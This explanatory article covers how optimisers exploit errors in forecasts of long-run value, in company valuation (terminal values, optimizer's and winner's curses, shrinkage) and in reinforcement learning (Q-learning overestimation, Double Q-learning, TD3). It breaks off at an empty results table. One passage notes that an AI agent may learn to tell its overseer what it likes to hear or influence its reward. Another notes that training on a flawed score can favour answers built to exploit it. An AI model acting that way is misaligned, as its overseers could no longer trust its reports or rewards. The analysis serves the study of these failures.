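# Gaming a Forecast of Long-Run Value: How Optimisers Exploit Their Own Value Estimates

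## Optimising a forecast of long-run value

Gaming a forecast of long-run value means raising a present estimate of some future benefit without raising the benefit itself. This can happen wherever someone must choose long before the results are known, as when a drug company picks a research programme, a pension fund buys a toll road, or a chess program gives up a pawn for an attack. The chooser relies on a *value estimate*, a present figure for the total benefit that the choice should bring in the long run. The *realised value* is the benefit the choice actually brings, which may not be known for decades.

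The *estimator* is whatever produces the forecast, such as a neural network, a spreadsheet, a professional valuer or a human judge. The *optimiser* is the agent, algorithm or manager that makes choices to get a high estimate. Any real estimator rates some options too high and others too low, so an optimiser that relies on the estimates will tend to choose overrated options. *Exploitation* is choosing an option because the estimator overrates it. This does not require dishonesty, since an investor who buys because they sincerely believe an inflated valuation has also exploited the error.

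### Jensen's single criterion

In *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function*, the economist Michael Jensen (2001) made one of the best-known cases for maximising long-run value. He started from the logical point that nobody can maximise in more than one dimension at once. Stakeholder theory, the view that managers should weigh the interests of employees, customers, communities and governments as well as investors, gives no rule for trading one interest against another. A manager therefore can't use it to decide between keeping a plant open and paying a dividend. Nor can anyone hold the manager to account afterwards, which Jensen thought helped to explain the theory's popularity among managers.

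Jensen's proposal, "enlightened value maximization", still requires a firm to consider all its stakeholders, but settles conflicts between them by one criterion, the firm's long-run value. He also criticised the Balanced Scorecard, a management tool that can track two dozen measures side by side. In the 2002 version of his article, he objects that it gives no overall score.

The goal can be disputed, since Jensen's claim that value maximisation also serves society holds only in the absence of monopoly and externalities (costs and benefits that fall on outsiders). But even if a board accepts the goal entirely, its managers cannot measure the firm's long-run value when they make a decision. The share price is itself a forecast of that value, made by other people. In practice, therefore, a company that adopts Jensen's criterion asks its managers to maximise an estimate.

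### How reinforcement learning defines value

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, has given the same objective an exact form. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* uses the example of a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. The *state* is the information the robot acts on, here whether its battery is high or low. Its *actions* are to search for cans, to wait for someone to bring one, or, when the battery is low, to recharge. The *reward* is a single number that follows each action. The robot gets one point per can and loses three if its battery dies and someone has to rescue it. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "search when high, recharge when low".

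Recharging earns nothing at the time, so a robot that looked only at the next reward would never do it. The objective is instead the *return*, the sum of all future rewards, with later rewards usually counting for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

*Discounting* shrinks later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. If the reward is 1 at every step forever, the discounted sum is 1/(1−γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99. This sum is called the *effective horizon* and is roughly the number of future steps that matter.

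A *value function* gives the expected return under some policy, either from a state, written V(s), or from a state and a first action, written Q(s, a). A state's value can differ from its immediate reward. In another of the chapter's examples, an agent wanders randomly around a five-by-five grid and loses a point whenever it bumps into the edge. One square gives a reward of 10 when the agent leaves it but sends the agent to a spot beside the edge, so its value is only 8.8 with a discount factor γ of 0.9. Another gives a reward of 5 but has a value of 5.3, because it sends the agent to a better spot.

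Value functions obey a rule that connects each state to the next one, s′:

V(s) = expected value of [R + γV(s′)]

This is the Bellman equation. Someone who knew exactly how the environment behaves could solve it and obtain the one correct answer. A learning program lacks that knowledge and has to estimate the answer. It can average the complete returns from each state, which is slow but uses only actual rewards. Or it can use *bootstrapping*, training the value function towards a target, R + γV(s′), that includes the function's own prediction for the next state. (Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, warns economists that this is unrelated to the statistician's bootstrap, a resampling method.) If the reward is 1 at every step and γ is 0.99, the correct value is 100, and a bootstrapped target of 100 contains 1 point of observed reward and 99 points of prediction.

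A program may also learn a *world model*, a simulator that predicts what follows from an action. Each run of a policy in the simulator produces a *rollout*, or sequence of steps, and the program can add up the predicted rewards. A program can also do rollouts in the real world, where the rewards are real.

### The same calculation in a company valuation

At a discount rate of 8% a year, 108 due next year has a *present value* of 100. A discounted cash-flow valuation applies this to a whole business. As Aswath Damodaran, who teaches valuation at New York University, defines it, the value of an asset is the present value of the cash flows that its owner expects from it. QuantEcon's *Prelude*, a chapter from an open economics text, writes the value of a firm as

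V(now) = profit now + β × expected V(next period)

where β is 1/(1+r) for a discount rate r. Apart from a small difference in timing, this is the Bellman equation with profit in the place of reward. A rate of 8% makes β about 0.926 and the effective horizon 13.5 years.

| Reinforcement learning | Company valuation |
|---|---|
| State | Condition of the firm and its market |
| Reward | Profit or cash flow for the period |
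| Discount factor γ | 1/(1+r) |
| Value function | Expected present value of the firm |
| World model | Spreadsheet of projected cash flows |
| Prediction inside a bootstrapped target | Terminal value |

Both figures are also used to make choices. In QuantEcon's model, the manager can sell the firm at any time for a fixed price, and the best rule is to sell when that price exceeds the value of carrying on. *Market Value Maximization and Markov Dynamic Programming* treats the whole task of maximising a firm's market value as the same kind of decision problem that the can-collecting robot faces. The manager in the QuantEcon model knows the probabilities of all future profits, however, so the value of carrying on is correct. Real managers have to forecast those probabilities, and one who overestimates the chance of high profits may turn down an offer they should have taken.

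Analysts project cash flows year by year for only a few years, then put a single figure, the *terminal value*, on everything after that. Many calculate it by multiplying the last projected year's earnings by a ratio taken from the market prices of similar firms. The method that Damodaran considers the most technically sound instead assumes that cash flow will grow at a constant rate from then on. The terminal value is then the next period's cash flow divided by (r − g), where r is the discount rate and g is the growth rate.

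Suppose a business will pay its owner 10 next year and the discount rate is 8%. If the payments then grow at 3% a year for ever, the business is worth 10/(0.08 − 0.03), or 200. If they grow at 4%, it is worth 10/0.04, or 250. The extra percentage point of assumed growth raises the value by 25%, but next year's payment is 10 in both cases. Even in the tenth year the payments are 13.0 and 14.2, a difference that one bad season could hide. The value rises more steeply as the growth rate approaches the discount rate, reaching 500 at 6% growth and 1,000 at 7%.

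Terminal value is usually the larger part of the sum. Décaire and Graham (2024), in *Valuation Fundamentals*, collected 78,509 analyst reports from 94 countries and found that terminal value made up 71% of the total valuation on average. At that share, a 25% rise in terminal value raises the total by about 18%. The growth rates in the reports typically ran from 1.5% to 3%, which for the business above gives values from 154 to 200.

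The Little Book of Valuation's *Terminal Value* describes analysts as exploiting this freedom by treating the perpetual growth formula like a piggy bank, to raid when a valuation comes out lower or higher than they feel it should. In their large sample, however, Décaire and Graham found that growth rates track the real growth of the economy and change slowly, and that analysts who raise their growth rate by one point move their discount rate by only 0.02 points. This makes it less likely that analysts adjust the two together to reach a price they had already picked. But these findings are averages, which can look sensible even if some of the individual valuations are not.

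Growth also costs money, which the example of 200 and 250 ignores. A firm grows by reinvesting part of its earnings, and its growth rate equals the share it reinvests times the return it earns on that capital. Suppose the return is 8%, equal to the discount rate. To grow at 3%, the firm must reinvest three eighths of its earnings, so cash of 10 implies earnings of 16. To grow at 4%, it must reinvest half, which leaves cash of 8 and a value of 8/0.04, or 200, so the faster growth adds no value. The Little Book of Valuation concludes that the assumption to watch is the excess return, the margin by which a firm's return on capital exceeds its cost of capital, and that growth matters only through it.

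So anyone who raises the growth rate to 4% and leaves the cash at 10 has assumed, perhaps without noticing, that new investment will earn about 10.7% for ever. That excess return of 2.7 points is acceptable under the same text's rule of thumb, which allows permanent excess returns below four or five points. Its other main rule, that growth should not exceed the riskless interest rate, allows 4% growth whenever government bonds yield more than that. These checks will catch a careless valuer, but they would not stop one who knew the rules and wanted a value of 250.

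### How the estimate and the value come apart

A mistaken growth rate can be too low as easily as too high, but optimisation favours options whose growth rates are overestimated. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) credits this wording to Strathern, who generalised the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control.

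*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four kinds of failure: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. For forecasts of long-run value, it helps to classify failures slightly differently, by how the optimiser encounters the estimator's error.

An optimiser may exploit errors in its value estimates by luck. Suppose a buyer compares twenty businesses, each truly worth 200, using estimates that scatter around the true value. The business with the highest estimate is the one whose error was most favourable, so the buyer pays for value that isn't there, even though the estimates are right on average. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. *Embedded Agency* (2019) considers it the easiest form of Goodhart's law to overcome, because Bayesian statistics provides a correction.

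Thin data is harder to deal with. An estimator fits the cases it has seen, and strong optimisation pushes choices beyond them. A sales forecast fitted to small shops will still return a figure for an enormous one, and if that figure is high, the retailer builds it. *Embedded Agency* compares this to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and adds that the change in behaviour can be sharp, which makes it hard to predict.

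Searching for errors in a forecast can also inflate it. An analyst can do this deliberately, trying one growth rate after another until the total reaches the price a client wants. An algorithm can do much the same without any motive, by altering a plan thousands of times and keeping each change that raises the estimate. The search can exploit any flaw it finds, including errors that are systematic or that occur in familiar situations.

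Finally, the optimiser may influence the estimator. Managers often supply the projections a valuer relies on, and sometimes they choose the valuer. An artificial agent may work for an *overseer*, the person or system that judges its actions and supplies its reward, and may learn to say what the overseer likes to hear. The standard theory of reinforcement learning excludes such influence by definition. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* places the computation of reward outside the agent because the agent must not be able to change it arbitrarily. A given company or AI system may or may not meet this condition.

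The amount of harm depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies a very simple case in which the measure equals the goal plus an error. When the errors are normally distributed, the law is weak. When very large errors are common enough, and more common than very large values of the goal, the law is strong, meaning that among the options with the highest scores, a higher score goes with a lower true value. The terminal-value formula gives some reason for concern because it magnifies overestimates of growth more than underestimates. If true growth is 3%, a forecast one point too high adds 50 to the valuation, while a forecast one point too low subtracts only 33. For an error of four points, the valuation rises by 800 or falls by 89. This asymmetry is a reason not to assume that valuation errors are normally distributed,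 though it does not establish that the strong form of the law applies to real valuations.

All of this is separate from the better-known danger of choosing the wrong goal, which *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) addresses. It proves, within its model, that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a proxy for the true reward will cause catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes the two problems: a trained system fails to meet the objective its designers wrote down, and that objective is at best a stand-in for what they wanted.

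Chess shows the difference between a wrong goal and a wrong forecast. A program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture pieces and lose the game, as *Finite Markov Decision Processes* points out. Anyone who looks only at its reward score will miss the problem, even when the game ends. A program rewarded only for winning has the right goal, but it may still overrate a position and steer towards it. The end of the game then exposes the mistake. Likewise, a business's results will show whether a valuation of 250, based on a forecast of 4% growth, was too high, although the manager who collected a bonus on that valuation may have left by then.

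## Why the option with the highest estimate disappoints

In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect that makes a buyer overpay for the business with the highest estimate, and showed that it comes from the choice itself. They assumed that each estimate is unbiased, meaning that if a valuer appraised the same business many times, with fresh errors each time, the average appraisal would equal the true value.

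The proof compares the *chosen* option, which has the highest estimate, with the *best* option, which has the highest true value. They may be the same option.

estimate of chosen − value of chosen
≥ estimate of chosen − value of best
≥ estimate of best − value of best

The first step holds because no option is worth more than the best one, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than the chosen one. The last line averages zero because the errors don't affect which option is best and the estimate of that option is unbiased. The first line, which is the buyer's disappointment, must therefore average zero or more. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022), in *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?*, prove that this average is above zero whenever the errors might lead the buyer to choose an inferior option.

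### How large the disappointment is

Suppose three options are all truly worth zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the buyer expects 0.85 and gets nothing. On any other scale, the disappointment is 85% of the standard deviation of the errors. It grows with the number of options, as an integral in Ben-Haim (2019), *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, allows anyone to calculate:

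| Equally good options | Expected disappointment, in standard deviations of the error |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

If valuation errors have a standard deviation of 40, a buyer choosing among twenty businesses that are all truly worth 200 should expect the highest estimate to be about 275. With a hundred businesses, it would be about 300.

Equal options are the worst case, because choosing among them gains nothing. When one option really is better, it will often have the highest estimate for that reason. Smith and Winkler put the expected disappointment at 0.54 for true values of −1, 0 and 1, and at 0.21 for true values of −2, 0 and 2. They had first reported 0.22 and 0.05, but corrected both figures in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) after a consultant noticed an error in the simulation.

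The old figures measure the gap between the top estimate and the value of the best option, which is the middle line of the proof. The missing 0.32 is what the buyer loses by picking the wrong option, which happens 27% of the time. *Valuing Winners* (2026) finds that the gap, the loss and their sum are all in use as measures, and argues that the right correction depends on the decision-maker's aim. A company that has to budget for the result needs to know the full 0.54, while one that only wants the best option should care about the 0.32.

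Even so, picking the highest estimate gives this buyer an average value of 0.68, while picking at random would give zero. The statistician Andrew Gelman likewise argues in a blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), that the decisions need not be bad, but the value the optimiser reports for them is too high.

The calculations also assume that errors are independent. If a company values every project with the same mistaken oil price, the mistake may raise all the estimates without favouring any one of them. Shared errors therefore reduce the disappointment that comes from selection, though the company may still badly misjudge the value of every project.

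### The winner's curse in auctions

An auction selects among bidders rather than among options. Several oil companies estimate the value of the same drilling rights, and each bids according to its estimate. The company that overestimates most tends to win, so the winner's estimate can be too high on average even if every company's estimate is unbiased.

*Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites a review's figures from a lease sale and from experiments. In the 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totalled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. The bids varied widely, but the winners didn't necessarily lose money, since the oil might have been worth more than they bid. Classroom experiments provide better evidence because the experimenter knows the true value. When students bid for a jar worth $8.00, the average winning bid was $10.01. In other experiments,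 groups of three or four bidders made some profit, while groups of six or seven lost money.

A bidder can avoid the winner's curse by asking what the item would be worth if everyone else's estimate were lower, and bidding less accordingly. The size of the reduction depends partly on how the rivals bid. Someone choosing alone among projects has no rivals, so correcting the estimate is a purely statistical problem.

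### Shrinking the estimate

Smith and Winkler's solution is to treat each estimate as evidence and combine it with what the buyer knew beforehand. Suppose the true values of businesses are normally distributed with mean m and variance σ². This is the *prior*. Each estimate e adds an independent normal error with variance τ². Having seen the estimate, the buyer should expect the business to be worth

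m + [σ² / (σ² + τ²)] × (e − m)

The fraction is the prior variance divided by the total variance. It is close to 1 when businesses differ a lot and the errors are small, and close to 0 when the differences between estimates are mostly noise. Statisticians call this adjustment *shrinkage* because it pulls every estimate towards the mean.

Suppose businesses are worth 200 on average with a standard deviation of 30, and the errors have a standard deviation of 40. The fraction is 900/(900 + 1,600), or 0.36. An estimate of 290, about what the highest of twenty would be, shrinks to 200 + 0.36 × 90, or about 232.

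The same formula applies however many businesses the buyer looked at, because 232 is the average true value of all businesses with an estimate of 290, including those that happened to come top. If the prior and the noise are right, the expected disappointment is zero.

When all the estimates are equally noisy, shrinkage leaves their order unchanged and corrects only the buyer's expectations. Otherwise, it can change which business the buyer should choose. Suppose a more careful valuer, whose errors have a standard deviation of 15, values a second business at 260. The fraction for this estimate is 0.8, so it shrinks to 248, and the second business is the better buy.

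All this depends on a sound prior. Several readers of the blog post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* asked where the prior would come from, and one complained that the adjusted figures are just more estimates. The objection is strong for one-off decisions, but organisations that make many similar decisions can estimate a prior from their records. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) does this at Meta, which runs randomised trials of product changes and launches the ones that seem to work. Past trials show how much the true effects vary, and the size of each new trial determines how noisy its result is. For most estimates of long-run value, the noise can't be calculated this way.

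Whether shrinkage is enough also depends on where the options come from. Mudd and colleagues explain that shrinkage needs no further correction when a company tests many different changes and launches those that pass. But if a team tests one change repeatedly and counts only the successful trials, shrinking those results won't remove the bias unless the team also models how it picked them.

Another remedy is to evaluate the chosen option with fresh data. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) traces the ordinary winner's curse to using the same dataset to optimise a policy and evaluate it. A second estimate with independent errors would be unbiased even for the winner. But fresh data on long-run value may not exist for decades, and a second valuer who works from the same projections will repeat many of the first one's errors.

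### Do chosen projects fall short in practice?

Vilkkumaa and Liesiö cite an earlier finding that 90% of large transport projects worldwide go over budget, with an average overrun of 27.6%. Bent Flyvbjerg, whose research established much of the evidence for these overruns, has argued that promoters must be misrepresenting the costs, because honest errors would be spread more evenly around zero.

Because of the optimizer's curse, an average overrun can't prove deception. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, proved that unbiased forecasts will produce overruns on average if they have any influence on which projects go ahead. They illustrated this with 461 road and rail proposals that competed for a place in Sweden's transport plan. They treated the official costs and benefits as true, added random errors, and selected the 100 projects with the best apparent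 ratio of benefit to cost. The selected projects fell short of their estimates, and a stricter cut-off made the shortfall larger, but they still did far better than a random selection would have. Eliasson and Fosgerau do accept that deception happens and that there is good evidence of it.

Vilkkumaa and Liesiö tried to measure how much of a cost overrun came from selection. They looked at 5,610 highway contracts that California's transport department awarded between 2000 and 2014, usually to the lowest bidder. The winning bids totalled $24.88 billion and the department paid $27.65 billion, an overrun of $2.77 billion, or 11%.

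Nobody knows what the losing bidders would have cost, but 131 contracts had only one bid, so selection among bids cannot explain their overruns. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö used these contracts to estimate the systematic error and found that bids were about 2.7% too low. They then used a statistical model to infer the costs they could not observe in the other contracts.

| Source of the overrun | Share | 95% interval |
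|---|---|---|
| Systematic error | 24% | 0–45% |
| Selection | 67% | 49–82% |
| Unexplained | 9% | 3–20% |

The first row includes deliberate optimism along with honest optimism and omissions from the plans, so on these figures, penalties for dishonest forecasts could have removed at most about a quarter of the overrun.

The estimate relies heavily on the 131 contracts. Contractors are known to bid low and recover the money through items whose quantities they expect to grow. A contractor facing five rivals has more reason to do this than one facing none. If so, the single-bid contracts understate strategic bidding, and the model counts some of that bidding as selection. The intervals, though wide, do not allow for this.

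According to Vilkkumaa and Liesiö's model, shrinkage would have cut the overrun from 11.1% to 2.3%. They used the department engineers' cost estimate for each contract as the prior and selected on the shrunken estimates. However, they fitted part of the model to the final costs.

### When the errors have heavy tails

The shrinkage formula assumes normal errors, which are rarely extreme. Suppose values and errors are both normal with a standard deviation of 1, and an option scores 10 above average. The score could consist of 5 points of value and 5 of error, or of 10 points of error alone. The even split is about 70 billion times as likely, because two deviations of 5 are together far more likely than one of 10. So on average, half of even a very high score is real, and selecting more strongly for high scores keeps finding better options.

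When errors are *heavy-tailed*, the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the error grows. Suppose that one valuation in a thousand contains a slip that adds between 1,000 and 100,000 to the estimate. A buyer choosing from ten businesses has only a 1% chance of encountering a slip and, with the standard deviations of 30 and 40 used above, can expect to get a business worth about 227. A buyer choosing from 10,000 businesses can expect about ten slips and will usually pick the business with the largest one. That business is worth only 200 on average, so the buyer with more choices tends to do worse.

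Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version of this. They considered an optimiser that accepts only options whose score, the sum of value and error, exceeds a threshold. If the errors are independent of the values and have sufficiently heavier tails, then as the threshold rises, the average value of the accepted options falls back to the average value of all options. If the errors are independent and their tails are light enough, and value has no upper limit, the average value of the accepted options instead rises without limit.

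*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) later examined what happens between these extremes. It studied picking the top-scoring of N candidates, as some AI systems do with their draft answers, when true value has an upper limit. With normal errors, the winner's true value approaches that limit as N grows. With errors from the Laplace distribution, whose tails are exactly exponential, it levels off below the limit. With heavy-tailed errors, it rises at first and then returns to the average.

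The decline can start very late. In simulations with up to 512 candidates, Gui and colleagues saw a clear decline for the heaviest tails, but for a milder heavy-tailed distribution the winner's value was still rising at 512. Steady improvement in a test therefore can't rule out a decline under a longer search. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* gives a rough rule for how selective an optimiser can safely be when errors have thick tails. If the measure's correlation with the goal is 0.99, selecting a group smaller than the top 14% may be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

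Normally distributed errors can also do serious harm if their size depends on an option's true value. When the worst options are the hardest to value, their estimates vary the most, so the very highest estimates belong mainly to them. Gui and colleagues proved that selecting strongly for high estimates can then do worse than choosing at random.

Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, networks that learn to score text as people would, and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. Terminal values are more worrying. In the earlier example of a business that pays 10 next year, discounted at 8%, a value above 1,000 requires a growth forecast between 7% and 8%. A value above 2,000 requires a forecast between 7.5% and 8%, and one above 4,000 requires a forecast between 7.75% and 8%. Each doubling of the value halves the range of forecasts that would produce it, and so roughly halves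 the probability. The value therefore has a heavy tail even if errors in the growth forecast are normally distributed.

A cap on the growth rate removes this tail, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded score prevents the worst outcome in general. They also point out that a cap has a drawback where true values are heavy-tailed. If a trading program's rewards were capped, the size of its largest gains and losses would not affect its reward.

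An extreme estimate should therefore be shrunk only a little if the true values have a heavier tail than the errors, and a lot if the errors have the heavier tail. The method that Mudd and colleagues use at Meta assumes that very large true effects occur, so it shrinks estimates less as they grow. If the prior variance and the noise variance are both 1, ordinary shrinkage towards zero turns an estimate of 2 into 1 and an estimate of 10 into 5. Their method gives about 1.1 and 9.6. This makes sense for a trial with many users, because averaging over them makes the noise close to normal. If the method were applied to a terminal value, it would shrink the largest estimates least, even though they are the most likely to be mistakes.

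### Options built to score well

Even a correct prior and a correct error distribution describe the options that existed before optimisation began. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how optimisation can change the mix of options. In its example, a text generator produces two ordinary answers 49% of the time each and a third answer 2% of the time. The score gives 60% of its weight to how acceptable an answer is and 40% to an irrelevant feature, which is strong in the third answer. Across the generator's original output, higher-scoring answers tend to be more acceptable. But the third answer has the highest score, so training on the score makes it more common. A shrinkage factor fitted to the original output would then be wrong for the trained generator's output.

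The same thing can happen to the buyer who shrinks 290 to 232. That correction is right for businesses whose estimates reached 290 by chance. But if a seller adjusted an average business's projections until the estimate reached 290, the business is still worth 200, and the buyer overpays by 32. A seller who knows the formula can raise the estimate to 450, which the buyer shrinks to 290.

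## How learned value functions inflate their own estimates

Q-learning, one of the most popular reinforcement learning algorithms, is exposed to the optimizer's curse at every update, whereas a buyer who overpays because of the curse makes the mistake once. Each update picks the highest of several noisy estimates and then trains other estimates on the result, which can spread the error.

The algorithm stores or computes an estimate Q(s, a) for each action in each state. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives a reward r and arrives in state s′. The algorithm calculates

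target = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

and moves Q(s, a) part of the way towards this target. The maximum runs over all the actions a′ available in the new state, on the assumption that the agent will choose the best of them.

Suppose the reward is 0, γ is 0.99, and the new state offers three actions that are all truly worth 50. The current estimates are 47, 50 and 53, so their errors average zero. The correct target is 0.99 × 50, or 49.5, but the algorithm uses the highest estimate, 53, and gets about 52.5. Q(s, a) therefore moves towards a target that is about 3 too high. When the agent later passes through a state that leads to s, the inflated Q(s, a) may be the highest estimate there and enter the next target. In this way the error spreads back to earlier and earlier states, even though the agent has never received a reward to justify it.

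### How the error accumulates

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how large this overestimation bias can be. They assumed that the next state has m actions with the same true value, and that each estimate has an independent error that is equally likely to fall anywhere between −ε and ε. The highest of m such errors averages ε(m − 1)/(m + 1), so each update adds an average of

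γε(m − 1)/(m + 1)

With ten actions, ε = 1 and γ = 0.99, this overestimate is 0.99 × 9/11, or 0.81. If the estimates in the next state are already too high by some amount b, the new target is too high by 0.99b + 0.81. When fresh noise enters at every update, the inflation grows until b = 0.99b + 0.81, which gives b = 81. An agent that earns 1 at every step would then have a true value of 100 and an estimate of about 181, although the noise never exceeds 1. With γ = 0.9, the inflation would settle at only 7.4, because the error accumulates over a shorter effective horizon.

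As with the optimizer's curse, the bias is largest when the options are equally good, and it disappears when one action is so much better than the others that the errors can't change the ranking. Thrun and Schwartz expected the bias to be close to its largest in navigation, because many small movements lead to equally good places, and smaller in games, because usually only a few moves are good.

Overestimation can occur even when the errors aren't independent. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) proved that if the value estimates for m equally good actions have errors that sum to zero and an average squared error of C, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). For ten actions and C = 1, it is too high by at least a third.

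Adding the same amount to every estimate would not change the agent's choices. Inflation does harm when it is uneven, and Thrun and Schwartz showed how this can happen. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and nothing before that, with γ = 0.95. The action that reaches the goal is worth 1, the one before it 0.95, and the one before that about 0.90. If each step has five equally good actions, and the errors in their estimates are spread uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1, the highest error averages 0.067. The second-to-last action then gets an average estimate of 0.95 × 1.067, or 1.013, which is higher than the average estimate of 1 for the action that reaches the goal. Estimates keep rising with distance from the goal, so an agent that follows them may walk away from it.

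On long paths, much smaller errors can make Q-learning fail. Thrun and Schwartz considered a 60-step path with five actions at each step, where every estimate except the first is correct. They found that Q-learning should be expected to fail at any discount factor unless ε is below 0.0094, or about 1% of the final reward.

They also trained a simulated robot to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. Training with the most successful of the six learning methods failed completely at discount factors of 0.98 and above. One of the weaker methods often overestimated values by 10 or more, in a task where no correct value could exceed 1.

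### Actor-critic methods

Q-learning has to compare every available action, which isn't possible when an action consists of continuous settings for several motors. Actor-critic methods avoid this comparison by using two networks. The *critic* is a value function, and the *actor* is a policy that outputs an action for each state. The critic learns from the target r + γQ(s′, π(s′)), where π(s′) is the action the actor would choose in the next state. Training then adjusts the actor to raise the critic's score for its actions.

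The target no longer contains a maximum, but training the actor has a similar effect because it favours actions the critic scores highly, and some of those scores are high only because the critic is wrong. The critic's next target includes the score of the action the actor chooses, so the error spreads to earlier states. In *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) proved that this produces overestimates under fairly general conditions. They also measured the overestimates in two simulated walking robots by comparing the critic's estimates with the returns the robots later received.

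Another experiment by Fujimoto and colleagues shows that much of the instability comes from the actor optimising against the critic. Many algorithms calculate the critic's targets with a *target network*, a copy of the critic that changes more slowly and so keeps the targets steady. The researchers varied how quickly the copy changed. The value estimates converged at every speed when the policy was fixed, but they diverged when the actor was learning from the critic at the same time and the copy changed quickly.

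### Why a fixed dataset makes it worse

An agent that acts in the world can correct some of these errors. If the critic gives an untried action a value of 60 and it is really worth 40, the agent will try it, get less than predicted and lower the estimate. The overestimate may even have been useful, because it led the agent to explore.

The bias from taking a maximum persists with more experience, because every new target includes another noisy maximum. *Double Q-learning* (Van Hasselt, 2010) demonstrates this with roulette. The player could make any of 170 one-dollar bets, which lose about five cents on average, or walk away for a payoff of zero. After 100,000 rounds of updates to every bet, Q-learning valued each bet at more than $22. A better schedule for update sizes reduced this only to about $9.60.

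Sometimes an agent has to learn entirely from existing records because experiments would be too expensive or dangerous. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) introduced the term *extrapolation error* for the unrealistic values that a network can assign to actions missing from its data. If the network gives a missing action a value of 60 when its true value is 40, the actor will choose it and the critic will use the 60 in its targets. The agent never gets to try the action, so no new data corrects the estimate.

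Their clearest experiment used a simulated one-legged robot. Two agents used the same algorithm and trained on the same data at the same time, but only the first controlled the robot. The second agent did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while the first agent's stayed stable. The data came from the first agent's actions, so it included the results of that agent's mistakes but didn't show what would have happened if the second agent had acted on its mistaken estimates.

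Training on expert data did not solve the problem. Fujimoto and colleagues trained an agent on a million steps from an expert, but the agent soon began to choose actions the expert had not taken. Its value estimates diverged and it failed to learn. An expert's records contain few bad actions, so they give a critic little evidence that those actions are bad. Fujimoto and colleagues then restricted the agent to actions similar to those in the data. Other methods penalise the estimated values of unfamiliar actions instead.

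### Choosing with one estimate and evaluating with another

The roulette experiment was a test of van Hasselt's own remedy, Double Q-learning. It keeps two value functions, A and B, and trains them on separate experiences. The target for A is

r + γQ_B(s′, a*), where a* is the action with the highest Q_A(s′, a)

Double Q-learning keeps two value estimates, A and B. The update to A uses A to choose the action and B to value it, and the update to B swaps these roles. Every update therefore applies the idea of evaluating a chosen option with fresh data, which works only to the extent that the errors of A and B are independent. In roulette, the method's estimates approached the correct values much faster than Q-learning's did.

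The double estimate can be too low, because A may choose the wrong action. In the earlier example with true values of −1, 0 and 1, the highest estimate averages 0.22 above the value of the best action, while the double estimate averages 0.32 below it. If all the actions were equally good, the double estimate would be correct on average.

An agent can perform better without its value estimates being much more accurate. In a small grid world with very noisy rewards, van Hasselt found that Double Q-learning learned much better policies than Q-learning, even though its estimate for the starting state was hardly closer to the true value.

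Five years later, van Hasselt and colleagues applied the idea to DQN, a neural network that learns to play Atari video games from the screen. Their version, Double DQN, chooses the next action with the current network and evaluates it with the target network:

r + γQ_target(s′, a*), where a* is the action with the highest Q_current(s′, a)

DQN overestimated its values in all 49 games tested. Double DQN raised the median score from 93.5% to 114.7%, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, DQN's scores fell as its value estimates rose sharply, while Double DQN was much more stable. But DQN already played Pong perfectly despite slightly overestimating its values, and the score on Centipede fell from 63% with DQN to 21% with Double DQN.

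The target network is also a poor substitute for an independent estimate, because in Double DQN it is an older copy of the current network. Each time the algorithm refreshes the copy, the two networks are briefly identical, and Double DQN is then the same as DQN.

### Taking the lower of two critics

This lack of independence is a bigger problem in actor-critic methods. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger found that, because the actor changes slowly, the current critic and the target network were too similar for Double DQN's method to help much. Training two separate critics worked better, but they still learned from the same stored experience and from each other's estimates. For some states, the critic meant to correct an overestimate gave an even higher value.

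Their algorithm, TD3, therefore uses the lower of the two values:

target = r + γ min[Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′)]

Here a′ is the actor's action plus a little random noise, so that the actor gains less from a narrow spike in the critic's scores. An action now produces an inflated target only if both critics overestimate its value.

Fujimoto and colleagues compared this with the other corrections on four simulated robots, keeping the rest of TD3 the same. The table gives average returns near the end of a million steps of training.

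| Robot | Lower of two critics | Double Q-learning | Double DQN | No correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
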